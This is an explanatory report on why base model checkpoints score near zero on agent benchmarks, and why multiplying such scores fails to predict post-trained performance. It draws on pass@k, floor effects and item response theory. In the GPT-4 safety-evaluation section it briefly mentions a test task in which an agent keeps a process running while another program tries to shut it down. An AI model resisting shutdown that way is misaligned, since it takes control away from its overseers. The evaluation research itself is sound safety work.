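# Near-Zero Scores of Base Models on Agent Tasks and the Floor Effect

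## Base checkpoints, agent tasks and floor effects

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where tokens are words and fragments of words. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters, many billions of them in a large model, until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of web pages, books, source code and forum threads. In post-training, they adjust the same parameters further, first by training the model on examples of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning), then by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to good results (reinforcement learning). The resulting model follows instructions, answers questions and operates software tools.

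A base checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from after some or all of its pretraining and before any post-training. It only continues text, so if it is given a bug report from a code-hosting site, a likely continuation is the rest of the web page, such as a second user reporting the same problem or a maintainer asking for a version number. Nothing in the text marks the report as an order to fix the bug. A post-trained model starts on the repair because its developers trained it on many exchanges in which help follows a request. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, argue that evaluators should test base models as continuation models, not as incomplete chat models.

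Pretraining and post-training have become less distinct. Qin and colleagues describe pretraining their own model in five stages. The second stage included question-and-answer and instruction-following text, and the later stages included records of AI agents at work. Developers often call such late pretraining on selected data "mid-training". A base checkpoint from a run like this has trained on some of the material that post-training would otherwise supply, which is one reason two base checkpoints of similar size can behave quite differently on the same test.

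### One task from start to finish

An agent task takes many steps in an environment, such as a code repository, and is scored only at the end. A model by itself only produces text, so evaluators use a program called a harness, or scaffold, to give it the task, run the commands it writes and return the results. A tool call is a piece of the model's output in a fixed format that the harness can run as an action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, consisting of the model's text, its actions and the environment's responses.

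SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, includes a task called django-11099. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and two of its classes checked usernames with a text pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break, so the classes accepted usernames that ended with a line break. The entire human fix changes two lines in one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the true end.

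Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, documents its set-up in *SWE-bench Verified*. Each attempt starts inside a sealed-off Linux container that holds the repository as it stood before the fix. Epoch cuts the network connection and deletes the later version history so the model cannot look up the human solution. The prompt contains the issue text, the available tools, the token budget and an instruction to leave the tests alone. The harness then runs a loop in which the model takes one action and receives one reply.

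In a successful attempt at django-11099, the model might first write a line or two of reasoning and a tool call that searches the code for the validator's name. The harness runs the search and adds the output, a file path, to the text. The model asks for the file, and the harness prints it. The model then edits both patterns, and the harness confirms the change. A careful attempt would also include a short script to check that the validator now rejects a username with a line break. Finally, the model submits its work, and the harness collects the difference between the old and new code, called a patch.

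OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem comes with two sets of tests, both hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, to catch patches that break something else. An attempt earns its point only if every test passes. If the tests cover both of the Django classes, a patch that corrects only one scores zero, the same as an attempt that never found the file.

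The programming in the example comes to a couple of characters. The rest is procedure, and a mistake in any part of it can make the attempt fail. If the model leaves out a bracket in a tool call, or names a tool that does not exist, no action takes place. In *Before They Can Solve*, an NVIDIA study, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary agent benchmarks suit base checkpoints badly mainly because many of these checkpoints cannot reliably produce a well-formed call. Small error rates compound over many steps. If a model formats 80% of its calls correctly and the harness stops at the first bad one, the model would reach the end of a ten-step task about 11% of the time, however good its code. Most harnesses return an error message instead of stopping, but the model must then make use of the message.

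In other failed attempts, Qin and colleagues saw base models submit before changing any source file, or issue the same command over and over. Some models never submit, and the harness stops them when they run out of steps. Even in a harness that Qin and colleagues had adapted to base models, 35% of attempts by MiMo-V2.5-Base, the base version of a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, ended with an empty patch, compared with 1.6% for the post-trained version in its ordinary harness. An empty patch can also mean that the model found nothing worth changing, so some of that 35% may not be procedural failures.

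The fault may even lie outside the model. Yu and colleagues report that when they sent too many requests to a shared server, it returned nothing, and their software recorded this as an ordinary failed attempt. One model scored zero under those conditions and 0.347 in a clean rerun.

### The benchmarks and their faults

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks like the Django one, from 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the older SWE-bench and remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Evaluators do not always run all 500. Epoch, for example, uses the 484 that work reliably on its machines.

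Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Its release note lists repairs to 28 tasks, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points and left the ranking of 19 agents nearly unchanged.

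BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests research rather than programming. It has 830 questions with short, checkable answers and a fixed library of 100,195 documents. The agent explores the library through a search tool, and another model then compares its final answer with the correct one. According to an estimate on the project page, a person with a search engine could need more than two hours to answer any one question.

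BrowseComp-Plus also shows how much a score depends on the tools a model is given. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer search method. Similarly, when Epoch overhauled its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, results improved significantly for the same models. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together, for post-trained models as much as for base checkpoints.

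Later that month OpenAI published an audit that undermined much of the benchmark's credibility. Its engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them to have serious faults in the tests or the description. Some tests require a detail that nobody could infer. In one task they import a function by a name that the issue text never mentions, so a correct repair without that name fails. Other tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch had estimated earlier.

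OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had trained on the problems or their solutions. Every frontier model it checked could reproduce the human fix or the exact issue wording for at least some tasks. For the Django username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both the description and the fix from the label alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which it has since audited in a similar way.

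These faults matter most when comparing strong models, where a gap of a few points may reflect memory or luck with bad tests. They matter much less for scores near zero. The 362 problems outside the audit have tests that evidently accept a working patch, since o3 solved those problems consistently, so bad tests cannot explain why a model solves none of them. Contamination would, if anything, raise a base model's score. Models see most of their public code during pretraining, so a base checkpoint may have already trained on the fixes, and a modest score could be partly recall. OpenAI's check did not cover base checkpoints, so the size of this effect is unknown.

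### Counting more than one attempt

Two attempts by the same model at the same task can end differently, because the software that runs the model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Evaluators therefore often run every task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

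pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds once. Pass@1 is then 1/8, or 12.5%. Eight attempts form 28 different pairs, 21 of them without a success, so pass@2 is 25%. Pass@4 works out at 50% and pass@8 at 100%. The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. When c is zero for every task, pass@k is zero too, at every k up to n.

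Qin and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task in their adapted harness. It scored 7.4% at pass@1 and 24.2% at pass@8. If the model had had a 7.4% chance of solving each task on every run, pass@8 would have been about 46%, so its successes must have been concentrated on a minority of tasks. It solved none of those tasks all eight times, so even there it succeeded only occasionally.

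### Floors and ceilings

School and psychological testers have long known that when a test is too hard for the people taking it, scores bunch at the bottom and no longer show the differences among them. This is called a floor effect. SCOPE's *It is time to examine low performance in learning assessments* gives the example of a country where 40% of learners score zero. Some of them may be close to reading and others far from it, but officials cannot tell from the results which are which, or whether a programme aimed at these pupils works. The opposite is a ceiling effect, in which a test is so easy that scores bunch at the top.

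Floor effects are well documented in intelligence tests, most of which do not measure an IQ below 40. In *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms*, Sansone, Schneider and colleagues (2014) describe earlier work with 217 children who had fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. On the arithmetic part, 94% of the boys got the lowest possible score. This floor came largely from the conversion of raw points into standard scores, which stops at three standard deviations below the average for the child's age. Sansone and colleagues instead used the raw points to calculate how far each person was from the average. A ten-year-old with 10 points on a reasoning subtest, where the average is 24.31 and the standard deviation 3.37, is 4.25 standard deviations below average, but the official score stops at three. Scores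 recalculated this way spread out again and agreed better with independent measures of the same people, which is good evidence that the differences hidden by the floor were real.

The comparison with agent benchmarks is only partial. In the IQ case, the information could be recovered from the raw points. A failed agent task yields only a zero, so any evidence of how close the attempt came has to come from the trajectory or from a further test that the evaluator designs.

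Whether a test has a floor effect also depends on which models take it. At least one post-trained agent solves each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the same tasks may be far too hard for a base checkpoint. Other tests can be too easy to separate the models well. Yu and colleagues found that ten base checkpoints all scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the post-trained versions of the same models ranged much more widely on SWE-bench Verified, from 39% to 81%.

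### Why test before post-training at all

One reason is that a developer may have several base checkpoints but only enough budget to put one through a full round of post-training. Yu and colleagues point out that the developer must choose before anyone can observe the agent skills the checkpoint is being chosen for. A developer may also want to track a single pretraining run to see whether the latest weeks of training, or a change in the data, made the model a better starting point.

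The other reason is safety. A large training run can last months, and a developer worried about dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, would like some warning before the model is finished. Agent benchmarks are already used in this kind of monitoring. OpenAI writes that tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models.

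To choose a checkpoint, a developer needs only the right ranking, as Yu and colleagues note, not an estimate of how good the chosen model will eventually be. A safety evaluator does need at least a rough estimate, and underestimating is much worse than overestimating. An evaluator who underrates a checkpoint may approve a model that turns out to be dangerous some weeks later, after post-training that added little except the habit of using tools properly, whereas a developer who makes the same mistake loses a good product.

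Some base checkpoints have scored exactly zero on SWE-bench Verified even though their post-trained versions solve as many as four in five tasks, so no fixed multiplier can predict the second score from the first. An ability is latent if a model's present score does not show it but a specific change to the prompt, harness or training would bring it out. A model with no latent programming ability would also score zero. What can an evaluator conclude from a near-zero score before post-training about what the model could do after it?

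## Scores of base checkpoints run without adaptation

Near-zero scores usually come from running a base checkpoint, with little or no adaptation, in a harness built for post-trained models and counting the tasks it solves. Two such experiments, from 2024 and 2026, scored both the base and post-trained versions of the same models.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In March 2024, the evaluation organisation METR, formerly ARC Evals, measured how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4's performance as an agent. It wanted a rough estimate of the safety margin evaluators should leave for later training, whether by the developer or by someone who has stolen the model's parameters.

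Its test had 195 tasks in 12 families. The group had not used them in its own agent development and believed that GPT-4's pretraining data did not contain them. Some were full agent tasks, such as fixing a fault on a server, building a small web service to a specification, or keeping a process running while another program tries to shut it down. But question answering and reasoning accounted for about 61% of the weight, including 20% for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 15% for rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, which the group intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a higher limit would probably not have helped.

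ARC Evals ran the base model in its simplest harness, which had one tool for shell commands and one for Python. The harness read the model's actions from ordinary text, which suits a base model better than a strict tool-call format. The only change for the base model was to the prompt, which also included a few-shot demonstration, a worked example of an agent's behaviour for the model to imitate.

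The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points, 95% confidence interval). In the same harness, OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded on 30% (±6 points). ARC Evals compares this gain to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent. The group then added more tools to the harness and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the June 2023 model's score from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the gain from OpenAI's post-training.

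A score of 5% on this test may reflect very little agent ability. GPQA questions normally have four answer choices. If the group kept that format, a model that only submitted a random letter for each GPQA question would get a quarter of them right on average, which is worth 5 points because GPQA makes up 20% of the score. The group doesn't break down results by task family, so the base model's successes could just as well have come from a few easy programming puzzles.

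ARC Evals also gives reasons to think the gap between the two versions is exaggerated. Its staff spent only a day or two prompting the base model and thought more work would probably improve its results. They also chose tasks they expected to be at an informative level for current agents. For some task families, they first ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent solved something. This selection will tend to favour post-trained GPT-4, a close relative of GPT-4 Turbo. However, the tasks had little to do with dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have optimised less for those, which would leave more for later training to add.

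ARC Evals also tried two open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic harness with the same post-trained model. If the choice of agent program can lower a post-trained model's score that much, the base model's 5% must partly reflect the one prompt it was given, which a few people wrote in a day or two. The group concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction following and basic agent work before testing it.

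### Six base checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified

In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested six base checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified, including NVIDIA's Nemotron models and models from DeepSeek. They gave the checkpoints only the task statement, with no part of a recorded attempt to continue. All scores are pass@1.

| Model | Post-trained score (%) | Base score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6 | 0.0 |
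| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 69.2 | 20.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano | 38.8 | 0.0 |

Five of the six base checkpoints solved no tasks. They include the model families with the highest and lowest post-trained scores of the ten that Yu and colleagues studied, so their base scores don't reflect the 42-point gap between them. The post-trained scores are public figures where the team could find them and the team's own measurements elsewhere, so the harness and the post-training recipe differ from row to row. These differences affect small gaps, such as the 1.5 points between Nemotron Ultra and Qwen, but not the overall pattern.

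The one score above zero, Qwen's, is a poor guide to how the models rank after post-training. Qwen ends up fourth of the six, about ten points or more behind both DeepSeek models. The six checkpoints form 15 pairs, and ten of those are tied at zero. Qwen has the higher base score in the other five, but after post-training it beats only Nemotron Super and Nemotron Nano, so the base scores pick the winner about as well as chance would. Yu and colleagues attribute Qwen's score more to familiarity with agent-formatted text than to coding ability. The same checkpoint reached 34.2% and 39.2% in two harnesses that Qin and colleagues had adapted to base models.

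The GPT-4 result offers no correction factor either. Its ratio of about six between post-trained and base scores would turn Qwen's 20.2% into 121%.

Yu and colleagues do not say which harness they used for the scores in the table or how many attempts they allowed per task. They plausibly used mini-swe-agent, which they used elsewhere in the study to record successful attempts by post-trained models. They also built a software bridge that turns an agent program's requests into plain text for a base model to continue, but they describe it only for runs that begin partway through a recorded solution. The six end-to-end runs probably needed a similar translation, and its quality matters a great deal. With an early version of the bridge, 47.9% of one checkpoint's outputs continued in prose when the model should have acted, even though the prompt already contained many steps of a competent agent's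 work. More than half of those outputs went on to invent a tool's reply or a message from the user.

A model that scores zero may still have a small chance of solving each task, and how small depends on the number of attempts. If each checkpoint tried each of the 500 tasks once, a model with a 0.6% chance on every task would have about a one in twenty chance of solving none. With eight attempts per task, a model with about a 0.075% chance per attempt would be equally likely to solve none. Yu and colleagues write that pass@k for base models is typically zero even at very large k, but their table has only pass@1.

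### Zeros that come from the test

A zero can also come from the testing infrastructure. The best-documented case is the model that scored zero on an overloaded server and 0.347 in a clean rerun. Yu and colleagues explain that the server refused requests above a concurrency limit, the software retried until it reached its retry limit, and the model's turn came back empty. The attempt then ended with a patch that contained only edits replayed from a recorded solution and none from the model, so it failed the tests. Across the affected models, the error grew with the share of refused requests. A milder overload would therefore have produced a score that was too low but not zero, and there would have been little reason to question it.

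To fix these problems, the team kept the number of simultaneous requests below the measured limit and deleted any empty results that the software had written during an overload. When the software resumes an interrupted run, it skips every task that already has a result file, so it would never have rerun the tasks with empty files. The team also logged test runs that rejected a patch separately from those that could not start. When the bridge could not read a model's turn, it raised an error instead of returning an empty turn, which the agent program would have treated as a decision to stop.

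Nothing suggests that the overload caused the five zeros in the table, since it affected runs that started from recorded solutions. Qwen scored 20.2%, so the end-to-end set-up could register a success. Any of the other five models could still have scored zero because of a fault in its own server or text format.

The scoring program can also produce a false zero. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 0 on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, in every category that requires a call. The official decoder, the program that looks for a call in each answer, found none. In 86% of its answers, the model wrote prose, typically an explanation with the call written out as Python code. The rest contained calls in a form the decoder could not read, in some cases only because the model had written the opening marker twice. With a more lenient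 decoder, the model scored 24.7 and 39.2 out of 100 on two parts of the benchmark.

The same fault gave Phi-4-mini a score of 100 on the BFCL questions where the right response is to make no call, because BFCL counts any answer without a readable call as a correct refusal. A high score on a test that a model can pass without producing a readable call deserves as much suspicion as a zero.

Fine-tuning raised Phi-4-mini's score on the first of those two parts well beyond 24.7, and format accounted for only about a third of the total gain. The rest came from changes in behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the model made a call for 60 to 68% of the prompts that needed one, even by the lenient count, and afterwards for 86 to 97%. It also tended to write a single call, or a loop, where the task needed several separate calls. Phi-4-mini is a post-trained model, so these numbers do not carry over to base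 checkpoints, but base checkpoints are probably more prone to this kind of mistake.

Before treating a zero as a fact about the model, an evaluator can check the pipeline, most usefully by running something through it that should succeed, such as the post-trained version of the same model. Yu and colleagues made a similar check for their runs from recorded solutions. They replayed a solution through the step that solves the task, with no model adding anything, and confirmed that the pipeline reproduced the known working patch. For the five zeros, they don't publish counts of empty replies, unreadable tool calls and empty patches, which would show where the attempts failed. The published results show that those checkpoints solved nothing under those conditions, but they don't show how far any attempt got.

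### What other laboratories report

Several research groups have avoided running unadapted base models on agent tasks. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) called it "not feasible" to test base models end to end on real agent tasks, because the models struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn work. They instead converted recorded solutions into multiple-choice and short completion questions. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) used these questions as a stand-in for agent runs and found that its base model, with 2 billion parameters, scored close to Alibaba's Qwen3 base model with 4 billion. About a year after *APTBench*, largely the same team that wrote it published the adapted harness of Qin and colleagues, so the obstacle was at least partly the harness.

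Other groups fine-tune base models before testing them. Yang, Wang and colleagues at Moonshot AI (2025) note in *Kimi-Dev* that software agents trained from a generic pretrained model often fail to use tools effectively or get stuck repeating the same actions. To compare versions of one base model after different amounts of mid-training, they first fine-tuned each version on the same 2,000 bug-fixing examples. They also tested the versions in a fixed sequence of single-turn steps, so the model did not have to run its own agent loop. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) call agent benchmarks unreliable before post-training and compare their NVIDIA models only after identical fine-tuning, on either 33 or 100 billion tokens. They add that the code editor company Cursor chose the base model for its Composer 2 partly by how well each candidate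 predicted code it had not seen.

This practice makes the word "base" misleading in published tables. Singhal and colleagues report 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified for a "base" model that had skipped mid-training but had been through the full 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning. *FACET* (2026), which concerns generating practice tasks for terminal agents, gives Qwen3.5-27B a "base score" of 40.82% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, measured before further fine-tuning on about 1,200 successful trajectories. The name suggests that this is the model Alibaba released for general use, since the company's base checkpoints carry "Base" in their names. Scores for a smaller model in the same family are consistent with this. Qwen3.5-9B scores 27.3% in *FACET*, while Qwen3.5-9B-Base reached 19.8% for Qin and colleagues, even with a harness adapted to it. Anyone who collected scores by label alone would find "base" models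 solving 40 to 60% of agent tasks, with no sign of a floor effect.

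## Why multiplying a floor score fails

An evaluator who has only a model's base score might try to estimate its post-trained score by scaling the base score by a post-training multiplier. This multiplier is another model's post-trained score divided by its base score. An obvious candidate is six, from the GPT-4 experiment, where the score rose from 5% to 30%.

Even for GPT-4, the factor is imprecise. The base score could plausibly lie anywhere from 3% to 7% and the post-trained score from 24% to 36%, so the factor could be as low as 24/7, about 3.4, or as high as 36/3, which is 12. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both scores are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. Treating the errors as independent narrows it only to about 3.8 to 9.4.

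Multiplying any base score above 16.7% by six gives more than 100%, which is how Qwen 3.5's 20.2% on SWE-bench Verified became 121%. The lowest factor in the range gives Qwen 69%, almost exactly the 69.2% its post-trained version scored, and the highest gives 242%. Nobody could have known beforehand which factor to pick. The five checkpoints that scored 0.0 stay at zero whatever the factor.

### How small a zero might be

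A defender of multipliers could reply that the true base rates are probably not zero, only too small to show up in 500 tasks. That may well be right, and statisticians have a quick way to say how large such a hidden rate could be. A model with chance p of success on each try fails n independent tries in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

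If n tries produce no successes, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. With no successes in 500 tries, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. The bound also holds for the average rate when some tasks are easier than others, because zero successes are less likely when the rate varies across tasks than when every task has the same average rate.

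Even if we generously assume that all five checkpoints have a true rate of 0.6%, that rate must be multiplied by 134 to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's 80.6% and by 65 to match Nemotron Nano's 38.8%. These are minimum factors. The true rates could be a hundred times lower, which would make the factors a hundred times higher.

More testing does not help as long as the score stays at zero. With eight failed attempts at every task, the bound would drop to 0.075% and the minimum factors would rise to about 1,075 and 517, so the size of the multiplier would depend on how many attempts the evaluator ran.

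### Five checkpoints with one score

Any rule that predicts a post-trained score from the base score alone, whether it multiplies, adds a fixed number of points or follows a curve, must give the same prediction for the same base score. The five checkpoints that Yu and colleagues measured at 0.0 therefore all get one prediction, although their post-trained scores differ by up to 42 points. The single prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 59.7%, which is 20.9 points from both the highest and the lowest of the five scores, and finding it requires already knowing those scores.

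The most defensible alternative to multiplying a score by a factor is adding a shift in log-odds. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% maps to zero and no added amount can push a score past 100%. The two models that scored above the floor improved by surprisingly similar amounts on this scale. GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30% is a shift of 2.10, and Qwen's rise from 20.2% to 69.2% is a shift of 2.18. Applying GPT-4's shift to Qwen's starting score would have predicted 67%, two points too low.

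A single match between different tests and harnesses could easily be luck. GPT-4's shift could be anywhere between 1.4 and 2.9, depending on where both scores fall within their intervals, which puts the prediction for Qwen between 52% and 82%. The method still produces sensible numbers for a model that solves a fifth of the tasks, but it fails at zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity and adding 2.1 changes nothing. Adding 2.1 to the log-odds of the 0.6% upper bound instead gives a prediction of 4.7%, about an eighth of what the weakest of the five achieved.

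Differences between the developers' post-training recipes probably explain only part of the spread among the five. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super with the same recipe, the models scored 28.5% and 53.1%. An evaluator who also knows a checkpoint's size or training data could probably tell such models apart, but the zero score would contribute almost nothing to that judgment.

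### Gains stated as training compute

Score ratios have another weakness, even away from zero, because ten points on one benchmark may represent far more progress than ten points on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) tries to avoid this problem by converting improvements into a common unit. A model trained with an amount of computation C gets some score after an enhancement, such as fine-tuning or a better prompt. C′ is the estimated computation that a plain model of the same family would have needed to reach that score, and the ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

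Asking Google's PaLM model to reason step by step improved its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than moving from the 62-billion-parameter version to the 540-billion one did. The larger version took about nine times as much computation to train, so the gain from step-by-step reasoning is equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training computation. That is probably an overestimate, because the larger PaLM was trained on too little text for its size and would have scored higher with enough.

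Converting an enhancement's benefit into an equivalent increase in compute relies on scores rising with compute. Where the data don't allow a direct comparison, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points, b. An enhancement that adds d points then has a gain of 10^(d/b). In one estimate, a tenfold increase in compute added 15 points on a question-answering test, and a more elaborate agent program scored 39 points higher than a simpler one, so the gain was 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the tenfold increase had added only 1.5 points, the same 39 points would have counted as a gain of 10^26. As b approaches zero, the gain grows without limit, even though the enhancement has not changed.

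This problem also occurs in practice. The same method gave a gain of 1,700 on a mathematics benchmark for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, and 1,200,000 when the model also voted among many of its own answers. The paper says that some of these estimates are implausibly high and that the straight-line assumption probably does not fit.

Testing base checkpoints on agent benchmarks is close to the worst case. The base checkpoints of Nemotron Nano, Super and Ultra, three sizes of one family, all scored 0.0 on SWE-bench Verified, so larger size did not raise the score. The paper warns that its measure "stops being meaningful" where scaling up the baseline does not help. It also advises against comparing an agent with a larger raw model, because no raw model can run code or browse the web. Comparing two agent programs would be more promising, but there was little data for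 that in 2023.

### Two models of hidden ability

The arithmetic so far doesn't explain how a checkpoint with a real chance of becoming a good agent can score zero. Two simple models help explain this, although neither is quite right.

In the chain model, a task takes n steps, the model must get every step right, and it has the same chance p at each one regardless of what came before. Its chance of solving the task is p^n. For a 20-step task, p = 0.75 gives 0.3% and p = 0.97 gives 54%. The step rates differ by a factor of 1.3 and the task scores by a factor of 171. How much a given improvement is worth depends heavily on the length of the task:

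| Steps in the task | Score at p = 0.75 | Score at p = 0.97 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.7% | 85.9% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 73.7% | 13 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 54.4% | 171 |
| 40 | 0.001% | 29.6% | about 29,000 |

If the chain model is even roughly right, a multiplier measured on one benchmark depends on that benchmark's typical task length. More than half the weight in the GPT-4 experiment was on question answering and reasoning, which usually take fewer steps than repairing a code repository, so a sixfold gain there is weak evidence of the gain on SWE-bench Verified.

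The chain model also implies that a zero rules out very little. On 500 tasks of 20 steps each, a checkpoint with p = 0.75 would fail every task about one time in five. The rule-of-three upper bound of 0.6% on the task success rate corresponds to p = 0.77. A zero is therefore compatible with a checkpoint that gets anywhere from none to about three-quarters of its steps right.

Unlike in the chain model, a real agent's steps are not independent. A model that understands a repository tends to get most of its steps right there, and a confused one tends to keep making mistakes. For example, a model might take the right step every time on half the tasks and half the time on the others. Its average step rate is 0.75, but it solves about 50% of 20-step tasks, not the 0.3% that independent steps would give.

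Agents also recover from errors, because a model can read an error message and try again. If every step in the chain allowed one retry with the same chance of success, p would rise from 0.75 to 0.94 and the task score from 0.3% to 27.5%. The chain model therefore exaggerates how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, particularly for post-trained models, which generally make better use of error messages. Part of the gain from post-training may be this ability to recover, which the formula omits.

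The gate model leaves out the number of steps and defines the success rate as g × c, where g is the chance that the model operates the harness correctly until it submits an answer, and c is its chance of solving the task if it does. A base checkpoint that cannot write a readable tool call has g near zero, so its score is near zero whatever its value of c. Suppose three checkpoints each have a true score of 0.2%. The first could have c = 0.8 and g = 0.0025, the second c = 0.4 and g = 0.005, and the third c = 0.002 and g = 1. If post-training raised g to 1 for all of them and left c unchanged, they would score 80%, 40% and 0.2%.

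The gate model fits the Qwen result quite well, since familiarity with agent-formatted text means a higher g. If post-training had added nothing to c, and the post-trained version always got through the gate, Qwen's base checkpoint would have had a g of about 0.29 (20.2/69.2). The multiplier would then be 1/g, which measures how badly the base model handles the harness, not how well it programs.

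Multiplying wrongly assumes that g, the model's ability to operate the harness, and c, its ability to solve the task, are separate. The model has to produce a good call at every turn, and harder tasks usually need more turns, so g falls as difficulty rises. Some skills also belong to both factors, such as choosing a sensible search term, which is part of both using a tool and finding the bug. Post-training also changes c. For example, most of what Phi-4-mini gained from fine-tuning had nothing to do with format. An evaluator who attributes the whole gap between base and post-trained scores to g will therefore overestimate what the base checkpoint could already do.

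### How much information a hopeless test gives

Item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and admissions tests, gives a way to measure the information lost at the floor. In its simplest version, every test-taker has an ability and every item has a difficulty, both measured in logits (units of log-odds), and the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. An item that the test-taker solves with probability p contributes p(1 − p) of information about ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information across items.

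The information from an item, p(1 − p), is largest when the probability of success p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends. A test-taker who is almost certain to fail an item would still be almost certain to fail it if they were a little better, so the failure provides little information about their ability. With 500 items at p = 0.5, the total information is 125 and the standard error is 0.09 logits. With 500 items at p = 0.002, the test-taker can expect one success, the total information is 0.998, and the standard error is 1 logit, about eleven times larger.

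A 95% interval around a score of 50% runs from about 46% to 54%. Around a score of 0.2%, it runs from roughly 0.03% to 1.4%, a fiftyfold range. Matching the precision of the 50% case would take more than 62,000 items as hard as these. If the test-taker solves no items, the estimate is minus infinity and the formula gives no usable standard error.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and the easiest tasks supply nearly all the information about a weak model. If 50 of the 500 tasks were easy enough for a base checkpoint to solve one time in ten, those 50 alone would bring the standard error down to about 0.47 logits. To measure base checkpoints, a benchmark builder would do better to add easy tasks than to add more tasks of the usual difficulty.

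A precise score can still measure the wrong mixture of skills. Item response theory in this form assumes a single ability, but the gate model suggests that a base checkpoint's score depends on at least two. At 20.2% on 500 tasks, Qwen's standard error would be about 0.11 logits, close to the best possible, yet its score is still a misleading guide to its rank after post-training.

Scores also don't have to be widely spread to be useful. In the NVIDIA study, the ten base checkpoints all scored between 73.2% and 82.8% on RepoBench XFirst, a test of completing code that depends on other files. Their ranking still agreed well with their SWE-bench ranking after post-training, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On MBPP, the short Python exercises, the spread was twice as wide, but the correlation was 0.09.

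### The dispute over sudden gains

The idea that a harsh scoring rule can hide steady progress came up earlier in research on "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models scored at chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Researchers had collected many of these by 2022. The pattern worried people in AI safety because it suggested that a dangerous skill might appear without warning in the next larger model.

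In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that these abilities seem to appear suddenly mostly because of how they are scored. They supposed that a model's chance of getting a single token right improves smoothly as the model grows. If a test requires an exact answer of L tokens, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. This is the chain model with tokens in place of steps. The formula assumes that getting each token right is independent of the others. They acknowledged in a footnote that this is untrue, but said that the results still look like the published jumps.

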